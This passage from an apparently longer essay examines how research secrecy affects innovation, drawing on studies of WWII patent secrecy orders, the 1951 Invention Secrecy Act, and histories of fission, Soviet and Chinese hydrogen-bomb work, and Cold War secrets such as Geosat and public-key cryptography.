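A scientist who switches subjects may publish as many papers as before. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) found this kind of change among American economists after a dispute within the United States. In early 2025, newspapers reported that federal agencies were searching grant applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". Economists at universities that depended heavily on federal money then became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use the listed words in papers about gender, race or the environment, compared with economists at less dependent universities.

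About half of this decline came from papers that mainly studied one of those subjects, so researchers were probably changing their topics as well as their wording. The decline also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding. But the more dependent universities did not publish fewer papers overall than the less dependent ones. A similar shift among scientists with Chinese partners could leave important questions unanswered without reducing the number of papers.

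The losses can also take years to appear. Papers published in 2019 often report projects that began several years earlier, when working with a Chinese laboratory seemed safe. Jia and colleagues therefore think their figures may underestimate the long-term loss, because projects that scientists didn't start in 2019 would have produced papers after the study's data ended in 2021.

None of these studies measured what the restrictions prevented, such as a weapon that a rival failed to improve, so their estimates cover only one side of the comparison a government has to make. Jia and colleagues, who came closest to examining the rival's side, found that the fields the NIH investigations affected most grew more slowly in both the United States and China, relative to 48 other countries. This finding does not establish whether the investigations caused the slowdown or which country lost more, though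 an official who wants to slow China might count it as a partial success.

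## What secrecy orders did to American invention in World War II

American patents from the Second World War offer some evidence on both the benefits and the harms of secrecy. Between 1940 and 1945, the Patent Office put more than 11,000 inventions under secrecy orders, and it lifted most of the orders on a single day. The economist Daniel Gross used that release to study how secrecy affected later invention and whether the inventions stayed out of print while the orders were in force.

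### How the government sealed an invention

Congress first allowed secrecy orders in 1917 and revived them on July 1, 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war. The Commissioner of Patents could keep an invention secret if publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". An inventor who disobeyed could lose the right to a patent and, from 1941, also face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

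Each patent application first went to one of 65 examining divisions. If the examiner thought that it concerned national defense, he sent it to a special office for review by the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush ran. A vote for secrecy from any one of these four agencies was enough for an order, and the inventor had no right of appeal. The inventor could offer the invention to the government and seek payment for its use if a patent eventually followed.

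Lifting an order early was harder. All four agencies had to agree, which took two to six months, and officials tended to "play it safe" by leaving the order in place. The orders could also endanger patent rights abroad. National Cash Register, an American manufacturer, risked losing British patent rights because its secrecy order prevented it from pursuing the required application.

By June 1945 the Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering about one application in every 25. In the peak year for each field, orders covered 61 percent of the radar applications and 71 percent of the cryptography applications that later became patents.

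On August 30, 1945, the new commissioner, Casper Ooms, signed an order canceling all remaining secrecy orders effective November 30, except those an agency asked to keep. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year. Most concerned atomic energy, and Gross left the atomic patents out of the study.

### Comparing long secrecy with short secrecy

The secret inventions received about 2.5 more citations from later patents than typical patents from the same field and year did; the average patent received 4.6. This doesn't mean that secrecy helped, because the reviewers were looking for important inventions, which attract more citations anyway.

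The mass release let Gross avoid this problem. An application from the summer of 1940 could stay secret for more than five years, while one from the spring of 1945 came out within months. Reviewers had chosen both for their importance. If their standards stayed the same, any change in the secret patents' advantage over open ones should reflect the length of secrecy.

Gross also found about 13,000 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open. The table compares secret patents with this group, after accounting for differences between fields and years. It excludes patents from OSRD's wartime research contracts.

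| Year of application | Difference in the chance of at least one later citation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1940 | −6.5 |
| 1941 | −3.9 |
| 1942 | −1.7 |
| 1943 | +2.1 |
| 1944 | +0.4 |
| 1945 | +6.4 |

Secret patents from 1940 were less likely than the comparison group to receive at least one citation, and those from 1945 were more likely. The total change relative to the comparison group was 12.9 percentage points. Since 86 percent of all these patents received at least one citation, Gross describes the 1945 secret patents as nearly 15 percent more likely to receive one than those from 1940.

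Secret patents from 1945 also received more citations than those from 1940, roughly 1.65 times as many according to Gross's main text and 1.77 times as many according to the appendix. The effect is clearest on whether a patent received at least one or two citations. The estimates for higher counts are too imprecise to show whether secrecy also reduced follow-on research on the most influential inventions.

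This comparison wouldn't be valid if reviewers had become more selective during the war, because the secret inventions of 1945 would then have been more important to begin with. The evidence suggests that reviewers became less selective, if anything. They sealed about 25 percent of the applications they considered in 1941 and 40 percent in 1945, though examiners may have been sending them more sensitive applications by then. The secret patents also didn't become longer relative to open ones, and longer patents usually receive more citations.

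As another check, Gross looked at companies' citations to their own earlier patents. A company already knew about its own secret inventions, so secrecy should not have affected these citations, and Gross found no effect. But this test is weak because only 11 percent of patents received such a citation, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large change.

The citation data also miss any patents issued before February 1947 that built on a wartime invention, because the Patent Office only began printing citations on patents that month. More of these are missing for an invention from 1940 than for one from 1945. Gross compared patents from the same field and year, which should have lost similar numbers of citations. The patents that reviewers considered but left open provide some further reassurance. They were also more important than average, so their advantage should also have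 grown as the record became more complete, but it didn't.

Patent examiners, rather than inventors, probably chose most of these citations, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but not that one inventor learned from the other. Gross also traced new words, as Iaria and colleagues had done for scientific papers. Words from secret patents filed in 1940 were much less likely than words from the comparison group to appear in at least ten patent titles by 1979, but words from secret patents filed in 1944 were more likely to. Fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents, so the word results support the direction of the citation results better than their size.

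### Lost follow-on research or forgotten inventions

A few years of secrecy could reduce citations over several decades in two ways. Inventors might have permanently overlooked inventions that came out late. Or secrecy might have prevented the follow-on research that would have come soon after each invention, without affecting how people used the invention later. Gross calls the second possibility a "lost generation".

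Gross counted citations from patents filed a set number of years after each invention. Secret patents from 1945 were 23 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to receive a citation from a patent filed three years later. The difference was 19 points after four years and about 10 after five, when it was no longer statistically significant. After 20 years it had disappeared.

This pattern fits a lost generation better than permanent forgetting. It also suggests that inventors did not simply postpone the missing research. If they had, the 1940 patents should have received extra citations later to make up for the early loss. They didn't, although the estimates for later years are too imprecise to rule out some catching up.

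### Contractors who could share their secrets

These losses all occurred among patents from outside OSRD's research program. Gross found no detectable loss of citations from longer secrecy among OSRD contractors' patents. Contractors held roughly 60 to 80 percent of the secret patents, so the evidence of harm comes from a minority of the secret inventions. When Gross combined the two groups, the effect was too small to detect.

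Contractors may have avoided the loss of follow-on research because they could ask permission to share their inventions, especially with military suppliers. Applicants had to explain why others needed the information and vouch for their reliability. If that is the reason, a government can keep an invention from the public and still get much of the follow-on research by letting the right people see it. The Los Alamos and GCHQ cases support the same conclusion.

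But Gross did not measure how often contractors received permission or whether those who received it were cited more. Many contractors were also large companies with strong research laboratories, such as Bell Labs and General Electric, and they had the government as a customer. These advantages might have drawn follow-on research to their inventions after the war even if the contractors had shared nothing during it.

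### Companies that left the field

Until a secrecy order ended, a company could not use a patent to stop competitors from copying its invention, and might not be able to sell or license the invention. Gross therefore examined whether companies that received many orders stopped patenting in the affected fields.

The sample included companies that had patented in a field before the war and received at least one secrecy order in that field during the war. The table shows how much less likely a company was to patent in the field after the war if secrecy orders covered all of its wartime applications there rather than almost none. The estimates account for each company's prewar record. "Small" companies are those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940.

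| Change in the chance of patenting in the field (percentage points) | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | −27.0 | −30.4 | −24.5 |
| Companies outside OSRD's program | −39.6 | −38.2 | −25.5 |
| Small companies | −67.0 | −64.6 | −40.1 |

OSRD's contractors showed no detectable decline. A company without a government customer had less reason to continue research that it could neither publish nor sell. Once it had hired people and bought equipment for another field, going back would have been expensive, which may explain why the effect lasted until 1960.

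Companies might instead have continued the same research and kept the results as trade secrets. Gross doubts this because small companies changed their patenting most, while large companies would probably have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. That argument is indirect, and patent records don't include inventions that companies never tried to patent.

The results for the most specialized companies need extra caution. Among companies that had patented in only one field before the war, those that later received many secrecy orders were already patenting less often in the late 1930s than in the early 1930s. The orders didn't exist in either period, so part of the postwar decline may have continued an earlier one.

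Gross also searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the company with the most secrecy orders. The 1944 catalogue contained none of the 45 new chemical terms from secret patents, compared with 50 of the 527 from open patents. The 1946 catalogue contained one of the secret terms, and the 1955 catalogue contained six, or 13 percent, close to the 15 percent of open terms it contained.

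The orders may have kept some chemicals off the market for several years, but the numbers are small. If secret terms had appeared at the same rate as open terms, only about four would have appeared in 1944. Most of the effect also came from other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have been unable to license those inventions. Customers might still have been able to buy a different chemical that did the same job.

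It is even harder to tell whether the orders reduced the country's total output of inventions. The fields with the most orders grew quickly before, during and after the war, apart from a dip between 1946 and 1948 that the end of wartime research may have caused. New companies may have replaced those that left these fields.

The effect on science is even less certain, because many scientific discoveries never lead to a patent. Scientists also work largely for credit, while a company that can't publish may still profit by selling its invention to the government.

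### Whether the inventions stayed secret

Gross also used the new words to test whether the policy worked. Before 1945, words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents or in Google's collection of scanned books, relative to words from open patents. In 1945 their use jumped, and it stayed higher through at least 1955. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. In the books, words from patents that reviewers had considered but left open showed no such jump.

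This is good evidence that secrecy kept much of the technology out of print, as the government intended. But physicists were also voluntarily withholding papers on fission, and the government classified its own research, so the jump in 1945 reflects the end of all these restrictions, not just the secrecy orders.

Keeping a word out of print also doesn't prove that an enemy lacked the technology. According to the 1946 report that Quist quotes, enemy scientists had often made the same discoveries.

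### Secrecy orders after the war

Congress extended the wartime system with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. The act limited each order to a year unless an agency renewed it. It also let inventors appeal an order and seek compensation for the damage it caused, even if the government never used the invention.

In practice these protections were weak, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Orders could continue without annual review during a national emergency, and the emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 kept this exception in effect until 1979. The number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in the summer of 1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958. No court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate, and inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department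 since 1945.

A secrecy order could also stay in force after the invention was declassified. In 1963 the government imposed one on Conductron's patent application for tiles that absorb radar waves. The tiles were also classified, and by 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of scrap that it couldn't easily destroy. The Air Force faced a bill of about $650,000 to dispose of this and other waste tiles, and it declassified the tiles in September 1970. The secrecy order on the application continued until February 1975, although Conductron had told the Air Force that the material had commercial uses.

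Peacetime orders are much rarer than wartime ones. The Patent Office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, or about one for every 5,000 applications. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied the effects of orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. They wanted to compare secrecy with disclosure, whereas Gross had compared long periods of secrecy with short ones.

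Inventors can't cite a patent they have never seen, so the study counted citations to the older, public patents that the secret inventions built on. If the government seals an improvement to a publicly patented radar design, for example, other inventors can't develop that improvement further, so they have fewer reasons to cite the original patent. The original should receive fewer citations than a similar patent whose improvement stayed public.

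De Rassenfosse and colleagues matched the older patents by field, year, whether their owners were American or foreign, and the exact number of citations they had received up to the year of the secrecy order. The main analysis, which covered orders that lasted at least three years, compared 505 patents cited by secret inventions with 1,244 cited only by open ones.

While the orders lasted, the 505 patents received an average of 1.35 fewer citations than the comparison patents, which the study reports as a 41 percent loss. By five years after the release, the shortfall had grown to 2.48 citations, or 45 percent. Both percentages are relative to the average for the two groups combined. Relative to the comparison patents alone, the losses are about 36 and 40 percent. A statistical model designed for counts gives losses of 29 and 33 percent.

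The older patents had therefore not caught up five years after the secrecy ended, which agrees with Gross's idea of a lost generation. Fewer later patents closely matched the wording of the older patents behind the secret inventions than that of the comparison patents, so the loss was not only a matter of which patents examiners chose to cite.

Orders shorter than a year hid nothing that would otherwise have been public, because the Patent Office did not then publish applications before granting a patent, which usually took about two years. If the loss had occurred simply because secret inventions built on less promising patents, it should have appeared with these short orders too, but De Rassenfosse and colleagues detected none.

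Companies familiar with military technology might have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. To check, the study separated citations by Defense Department contractors from citations by everyone else. Citations fell by about 27 percent of the average for contractors and 72 percent for the others. Since the others were less likely to know about secrecy orders or receive them, the drop probably reflects some lost inventions as well as fewer patent applications. This resembles Gross's finding that contractors suffered less, perhaps because they had other ways to learn about military technology.

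The study found no clear loss of citations from companies within 500 kilometers of the older patent's owner, but large losses from companies farther away. Nearby inventors may have learned about new work through personal contacts or already known the subject well, while distant ones depended more on published patents.

These estimates cover only inventions that the government eventually released, and inventors who abandoned one line of research may have made progress on another. The percentages could therefore overstate the country's total loss.

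### What happened when patents became easier to read

A secrecy order hides an invention and withholds its patent, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the missing information. The spread of patent libraries allows a cleaner test, because a new library gave local inventors more information without changing anyone's patent rights. Before the internet, the public could search complete patents only at these libraries or at the Patent Office's headquarters.

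In 1975, when there were 20 patent libraries, the Patent Office began a program to open at least one in every state. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with those around 267 other libraries. The comparison libraries were usually in the same state and already held other government documents.

After a patent library opened, inventors within 15 miles produced about 3.2 more patents a year for every 100,000 residents than expected, an increase of 18 percent. Estimates using other comparison groups ranged from 8 to 20 percent. The additional patents did not seem to be worse, since average citations per patent did not fall. The increase was smaller and statistically unclear between 15 and 50 miles away, and there was no increase beyond 50 miles.

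Libraries had to apply to join the program, so librarians might have applied where they expected local invention to grow. Furman and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain the result, because librarians would have had to predict precisely when the growth would come. Before the libraries opened, patenting had followed similar paths in the two groups of areas. Some librarians also applied for reasons unrelated to local inventors, such as the annual training in Washington. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, received patent libraries before San Francisco.

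Most of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere in the country. This suggests that inventors were picking up ideas from other regions, rather than just learning from the library how to patent inventions they would have made anyway.

The increase was largest in chemistry, where earlier surveys had found that patents contain especially useful technical information. Secrecy orders may therefore do more damage in chemistry than in fields where inventors learn less from patents. The wartime orders covered some chemical fields heavily. In the peak year, they sealed 62 percent of the applications on synthetic resins and rubber that later became patents.

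## How long scientific secrets lasted and what they delayed

Gross found that wartime secrecy orders kept new technology out of print, but foreign scientists may have had some of it already. To learn whether a secret delayed anyone, historians need to know when one group made a discovery and when another group had it, then estimate how much sooner the second group would have had it if the first had published. This is hard to estimate because the second group may have lacked money or materials rather than information.

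### The failed pact of 1939

Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, persuaded the British government to keep his patent on it secret. In 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues disliked the idea and thought his chain reaction couldn't work, and they were right about the methods he had in mind then.

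The discovery of fission in December 1938 gave Szilard a method that might work if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. By mid-March 1939, groups in Paris and at Columbia University in New York had each found that it released some neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, had answered Szilard's first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he accepted a majority decision to hold back the group's papers. By then the French team, led by Frédéric Joliot, had published.

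Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, so Szilard and his friends tried again. They proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists agreed, and so did a group in Washington. Niels Bohr accepted the plan but doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

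Joliot refused in early April. His team did not believe everyone would respect an agreement without precedent, and it needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. A news report had also wrongly credited an American group with the team's earlier discovery. On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. George Thomson in Britain and three physicists in Germany alerted their governments, which soon began supporting uranium research.

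If Joliot had agreed, Germany would probably have lost months rather than years. Soviet physicists measured the number of neutrons independently that April, and German physicists could have done the same. Quist thinks that even if Germany had hidden the discovery of fission itself, other countries would have made it within a few months, because groups in Paris and Berkeley had come very close. The news might have leaked even sooner, because the editor who collected the manuscript from the German discoverers was working for British intelligence.

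The pact would at least have been cheap for its members, since they would have kept reading one another's results.

### What American physicists withheld in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States carried on. Szilard asked a government committee to do something about this, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already begun to do so, asking the *Physical Review* not to print a paper he finished in February 1940, which argued that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications.

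In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that predicted a reactor would turn uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into a new element that splits easily. The element was plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to hold the paper back, but on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection with fission.

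Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organize a review of papers before publication. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to a small committee and then told the editors whether to publish. The system was voluntary, and Smyth calls it very successful. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the chemists who discovered plutonium that December submitted their findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war.

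This secrecy did not stop other physicists from having the same ideas. According to Weart, groups in France, Germany and the Soviet Union had also concluded by February 1940 that a reactor was possible with a suitable material to slow the neutrons. In the summer of 1940, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in Germany that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, and that December a British physicist recommended research on plutonium in a letter. The published Berkeley letter may have helped both physicists, so their proposals don't prove that complete secrecy would have failed.

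The withheld measurements may have mattered more than the withheld ideas. German physicists measured the properties of carbon wrongly and never saw the correct American figure. Secrecy did little harm to American research because Breit's committee could still circulate sensitive papers to selected physicists, and the physicists who wrote them expected to publish them eventually. Most of the country's physicists soon moved to war work, which left the committee with little to review.

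### Flerov and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. During the war he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred from this that the United States had a secret project, though he could not tell what it had found. In April 1942, according to The New York Review of Books, he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to restart its own research.

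Flerov's letter may have changed nothing. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that nobody knows whether Stalin saw it. Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American work since 1941, and other Soviet physicists had already got the idea of a bomb from published research. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) used recent papers, most of them foreign, to argue for military research. In September 1942, Stalin ordered uranium work to resume.

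Chernyshev (2025), of the Russian laboratory that designed the first Soviet bomb, calls information from spies "paramount" between 1941 and 1945 and thinks that Soviet work mattered more after that. He also argues that an earlier start would hardly have produced a bomb sooner, because the Soviet Union lacked uranium. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, describes a bitter dispute between Russian scientists and intelligence officers over who deserves credit, so someone from a weapons laboratory is not a neutral judge. But Chernyshev's point about uranium is plausible, because at the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, which it made from uranium, while the United States had produced about 950.

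Stalin did not immediately try to match the American project when he learned of it. Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet work, reported on the "colossal development" of research abroad and pleaded for more support, but according to Physics Today, Stalin made the project a top priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. The bombing, which could not be hidden, did more to speed up the Soviet project than any stolen report. The first Soviet test came four years later. American secrecy probably did little to delay it because spies had already passed on much of the research.

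### The spread of the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion, which releases far more energy. In the spring of 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out a two-stage design in which the atomic bomb compresses separate fusion fuel. The United States kept the idea secret, but four other countries had tested two-stage bombs by 1968.

| Country | First atomic test | First successful two-stage test | Time between them |
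|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2 years 2 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

Seitz's 1970 Defense Science Board task force argued that technical secrecy achieves little, on the grounds that neither Britain nor China "was long delayed" in developing hydrogen weapons. Its report did not mention France, which took longer than any of the other countries. France was also slow to produce highly enriched uranium, so its delay doesn't prove that secrecy worked. In every country, the time between the two tests depended on money, materials and political decisions as well as on information.

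Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow early American designs for a hydrogen bomb, but the designs did not work. Hans Bethe, another Los Alamos physicist, predicted in 1952 that they would lead the Soviets to the same failure as the Americans. Records from Russian archives largely support his prediction. Soviet scientists worked on one of the failed designs until early 1954, and found the two-stage idea only after giving it up. Fuchs had even told them that radiation could compress the fuel, which is central to the two-stage design, but they did not see why that was important, and neither did Teller and Ulam until about March 1951.

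If the United States had published the idea for a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1951, Soviet scientists would have had it almost three years sooner. They tested a two-stage bomb less than two years after finding the idea themselves, so secrecy may have delayed that test by two or three years. It did not stop them from building a less powerful hydrogen bomb of their own design, the "layer cake", which they tested in August 1953.

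When Britain decided to develop a hydrogen bomb in June 1954, it already knew from the American test of 1952 that one was possible, and British aircraft had collected fallout from American tests that spring. Norris (1992) suggests in *Questions on the British H-Bomb* that unusually heavy atoms in the fallout may have shown British scientists that the fusion fuel had been under enormous compression. But fallout did not reliably reveal the secret. Holloway cites evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the American test of 1952.

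The first British test, in May 1957, was less powerful than expected. *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, explains that the government kept the true results of these tests secret to avoid embarrassment. Kantrowitz had warned that officials would use secrecy in this way. Britain succeeded that November with a 1.8-megaton bomb, according to *Britain Goes Nuclear*. In 1992, Norris still did not know which British scientists had found the two-stage design or when, so it is hard to estimate how much American secrecy delayed them.

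The Chinese search is better documented. Zhang (2024) uses Chinese memoirs and other public accounts to reconstruct it in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*. A small group began theoretical work in December 1960, nearly four years before China tested an atomic bomb. The main weapons institute later spent about a year on the Soviet layer-cake design and concluded that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb.

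The institute's scientists then looked for clues in the foreign press. The Chinese public could not read foreign newspapers, but the scientists got special permission and borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library. They found only a sentence about Teller's "brilliant idea", with no explanation of it. Magazine photographs were slightly more useful. They showed that many nuclear missiles were long and narrow, which suggested that a hydrogen bomb was not a large sphere like the layer cake.

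In the autumn of 1965 the physicist Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to use its computers. A programmer there calculated a surprisingly high yield of three megatons, but only because he had entered 20 times too much fusion fuel. The mistake made the group realize how important the fuel's density was. By early November Yu had worked out how an atomic bomb could compress the fuel, and China tested a two-stage bomb almost 14 months later.

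Yu worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb about a year after China's first atomic test. If the American design had been public, China might have saved that year, and perhaps more if engineers could have started on the hydrogen bomb before the atomic test. It still would not have had a hydrogen bomb in 1960, because it had no atomic bomb to set one off. The 14 years between Teller and Ulam's discovery and Yu's are therefore much longer than the delay secrecy caused.

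### Secret research with civilian uses

Secrecy can delay people other than rivals. The table lists four Cold War cases in which secret research also had uses outside the military and intelligence agencies.

| Research | Secret work | Open discovery or release | What followed | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Idea in 1970, practical method in 1973 | Rediscovery in 1976 and 1977, release in 1997 | Public testing and commercial use | Outsiders repeated the work |
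| Laser guide stars | 1982 | Rediscovery in 1985, release in 1991 | Use on astronomical telescopes from the 1990s | Outsiders repeated the idea but waited for the engineering |
| Geosat sea-surface data | 1985–86 | Full release in 1995 | Detailed map of the ocean floor in 1997 | The field waited |
| Controlled fusion | From about 1950 | Release between 1956 and 1958 | International research, later focused on a Soviet design | Probably little difference |

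Before Cocks found his method, James Ellis, also at GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. Diffie and Hellman published the same idea six years later. The release of GCHQ's papers in 1997 changed who got credit but had little effect on the technology, because outsiders had been developing it for two decades. If GCHQ had published in 1970, outsiders could have started up to six years earlier. The actual delay was probably shorter, since few academics worked on cryptography then.

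Laser guide stars help telescopes on the ground take sharper pictures. Moving air blurs starlight, and astronomers can correct the blur with a mirror that changes shape hundreds of times a second. To measure the blur, they need a bright star close to whatever they are observing, but most of the sky has none. A laser can create an artificial star by lighting up sodium atoms about 90 kilometers above the ground. Physicist William Happer proposed this in secret in 1982, when the Pentagon was looking for ways to photograph satellites and aim lasers through the atmosphere.

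The French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published the general idea of a laser guide star in 1985, so it stayed secret for only about three years. But astronomers could not afford to develop it as quickly as the military did. When the US government released its work in 1991, military researchers had already used laser guide stars to sharpen images, and astronomers had done little more than create a test star. Earlier publication would have let astronomers use the military's designs and avoid some of its mistakes.

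Even after they had the military's results, astronomers took years to catch up. The Lick Observatory in California began to get good results in about 1996, and the much larger Keck telescopes in Hawaii followed in the early 2000s. Astronomers still had to pay for suitable lasers and make them reliable, so secrecy probably explains only part of their delay.

Geosat is the clearest example of secrecy delaying a field. An undersea mountain's gravity pulls water toward it and raises the surface of the sea slightly. A satellite can measure these bumps by radar and so detect mountains that no ship has crossed. The US Navy launched Geosat in 1985, partly because submarines need accurate gravity data to aim their missiles. The Navy spent 18 months measuring the oceans in detail and kept the measurements secret.

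Geophysicists could not repeat this work without a satellite of their own. The Navy released the data for the far southern oceans first, and by 1992 researchers had used them to map gravity there. It released the rest in July 1995, after the European satellite ERS-1 had made similar measurements. Two years later Walter Smith and David Sandwell published a map of almost the whole ocean floor, using both satellites' data and depth measurements from ships.

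Without secrecy, geophysicists could probably have made a rougher version of the global map in the late 1980s. They used the southern data soon after the Navy released them, so they had the necessary skills and interest. The final map also relied on data from the ERS-1 satellite, so secrecy did not delay all of its detail by a decade.

Controlled fusion aims to generate electricity from the reaction that powers a hydrogen bomb. American, British and Soviet scientists worked on it separately and in secret, partly because a fusion reactor could also produce material for weapons. In April 1956 Kurchatov surprised British scientists by describing Soviet experiments in a lecture at Harwell, their main atomic laboratory. The three governments had released most of their research by September 1958, when scientists met at a conference in Geneva.

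The scientists found that they had repeated much of one another's work. All three countries had tried to squeeze hot gas with strong electric currents, and the gas had escaped each time. American and Soviet physicists had also separately invented the "magnetic mirror", which uses stronger magnetic fields at each end of a tube to hold the gas in. Open research could have spared them some of this duplication and perhaps helped them understand the problem a few years earlier.

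Openness later helped fusion researchers choose between designs. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported unusually good results, including high temperatures, from a ring-shaped machine called the tokamak. Many foreign physicists doubted them, but the next year a British team took its own equipment to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures. American laboratories soon built tokamaks too. Such a visit would have been almost unthinkable before the 1958 Geneva conference. But 60 years after the conference nobody had built a fusion power station, so secrecy in the 1950s was not the main obstacle.

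Outsiders rediscovered public-key cryptography fairly quickly because the work needed little equipment. They took longer to develop laser guide stars, and they could not replace the Geosat data until a space agency paid for another satellite. Secrecy may therefore last longer when it covers expensive data or engineering than when it covers an idea. The fission research also fits this pattern, since several countries had the same ideas and Germany missed a difficult measurement, but four cases are too few to establish a rule.

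### Why famous secrets can mislead

Most of these secrets lasted between three and ten years before outsiders repeated the work or the government released it. This is broadly similar to Seitz's estimate of one to five years. However, famous cases are a poor guide to secrets in general, because historians can study a secret only after someone has revealed it.

Suppose governments hide 100 discoveries. Outsiders repeat 30 of them within five years, and the governments later admit they made those first. The governments also release 10 that nobody has repeated, and the remaining 60 stay hidden. A historian who studied the 40 known cases would conclude that outsiders repeat three quarters of secret discoveries within five years, when the true share is 30 percent.

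The 1970 task force wrote that "never in the past has it been possible" to keep truly important discoveries secret, and gave the atomic bomb and hypersonic flight as examples. Its members had access to many American secrets, but they could not have known about discoveries that other countries had successfully hidden.

Missing cases can also bias, in either direction, a comparison of how much secrecy delayed other researchers and how much it made them duplicate work. If GCHQ had never released its papers, for example, historians would have treated public-key cryptography as an ordinary academic discovery and missed a case of independent rediscovery. There may be other published discoveries that a government agency made first and never disclosed.

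Secret research that led nowhere is also easy to overlook, since few people write histories of failed ideas. Hiding a useless result usually delays nobody, so including these cases would make secrecy look less harmful on average. But a hidden failure can waste other people's time. Soviet scientists might have abandoned their unworkable hydrogen bomb design sooner if they had known the Americans had already rejected it.

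Famous discoveries also tend to attract more competitors than ordinary ones, such as an improvement to a radio or a chemical process, which might interest only a few companies. Ordinary secrets could therefore last longer. The wartime patents that Gross studied are a better sample in this respect because the government released most of them together, whether or not anyone had found a use for them.

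## Whether secret research contains more errors

Secrecy may let mistakes last longer. Quist writes that classified reports may contain more errors than open publications because fewer experts examine them, and that standards in a secret field may slowly decline as a result. He bases this on the opinions of experienced people, not on a count of errors.

### Making mistakes and catching them

The number of errors that remain in a field depends on how many mistakes its researchers make and how many their critics catch. Suppose scientists in an open field make 20 mistakes in every 100 results and critics catch 15, leaving 5. Scientists in a secret field, with less pressure to publish first, might make only 12, but if their few critics catch 4, 8 remain. Counting corrections would wrongly suggest that the open field has more errors left, because it had 15 corrections and the secret field had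 4.

Extra readers help most when there are few. If each qualified reader has a 5 percent chance of noticing a mistake, independently of the others, the probability that *n* readers all miss it is 0.95ⁿ. That is about 60 percent for 10 readers, 8 percent for 50 and less than 1 percent for 100. A secret program might therefore need only a hundred qualified readers to catch nearly every mistake.

People who trained together and work on the same project tend to miss the same things, so ten colleagues may catch fewer mistakes than ten strangers. The mathematician John von Neumann told the Senate in 1946 that even within a single country there is "always a certain inbreeding of ideas".

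Alchemy is an extreme example of research without critics. *What killed alchemy?* (2018) quotes a passage arguing that alchemists did many experiments, but their secrecy kept them from forming a community that could judge and repeat one another's work. Modern secret laboratories employ trained scientists and have tried to build such a community among people with security clearances.

### Secret journals and rival laboratories

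*Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a "classified community" at the US national laboratories, with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. The Atomic Energy Commission had classified journals by July 1948. By December 1955 one of them, *Nuclear Science and Technology* (1955), had a circulation of more than 1,000 and an estimated 5,000 readers. It published research that would otherwise have gone to an ordinary journal, and its editors invited readers to criticize articles and point out discrepancies in data.

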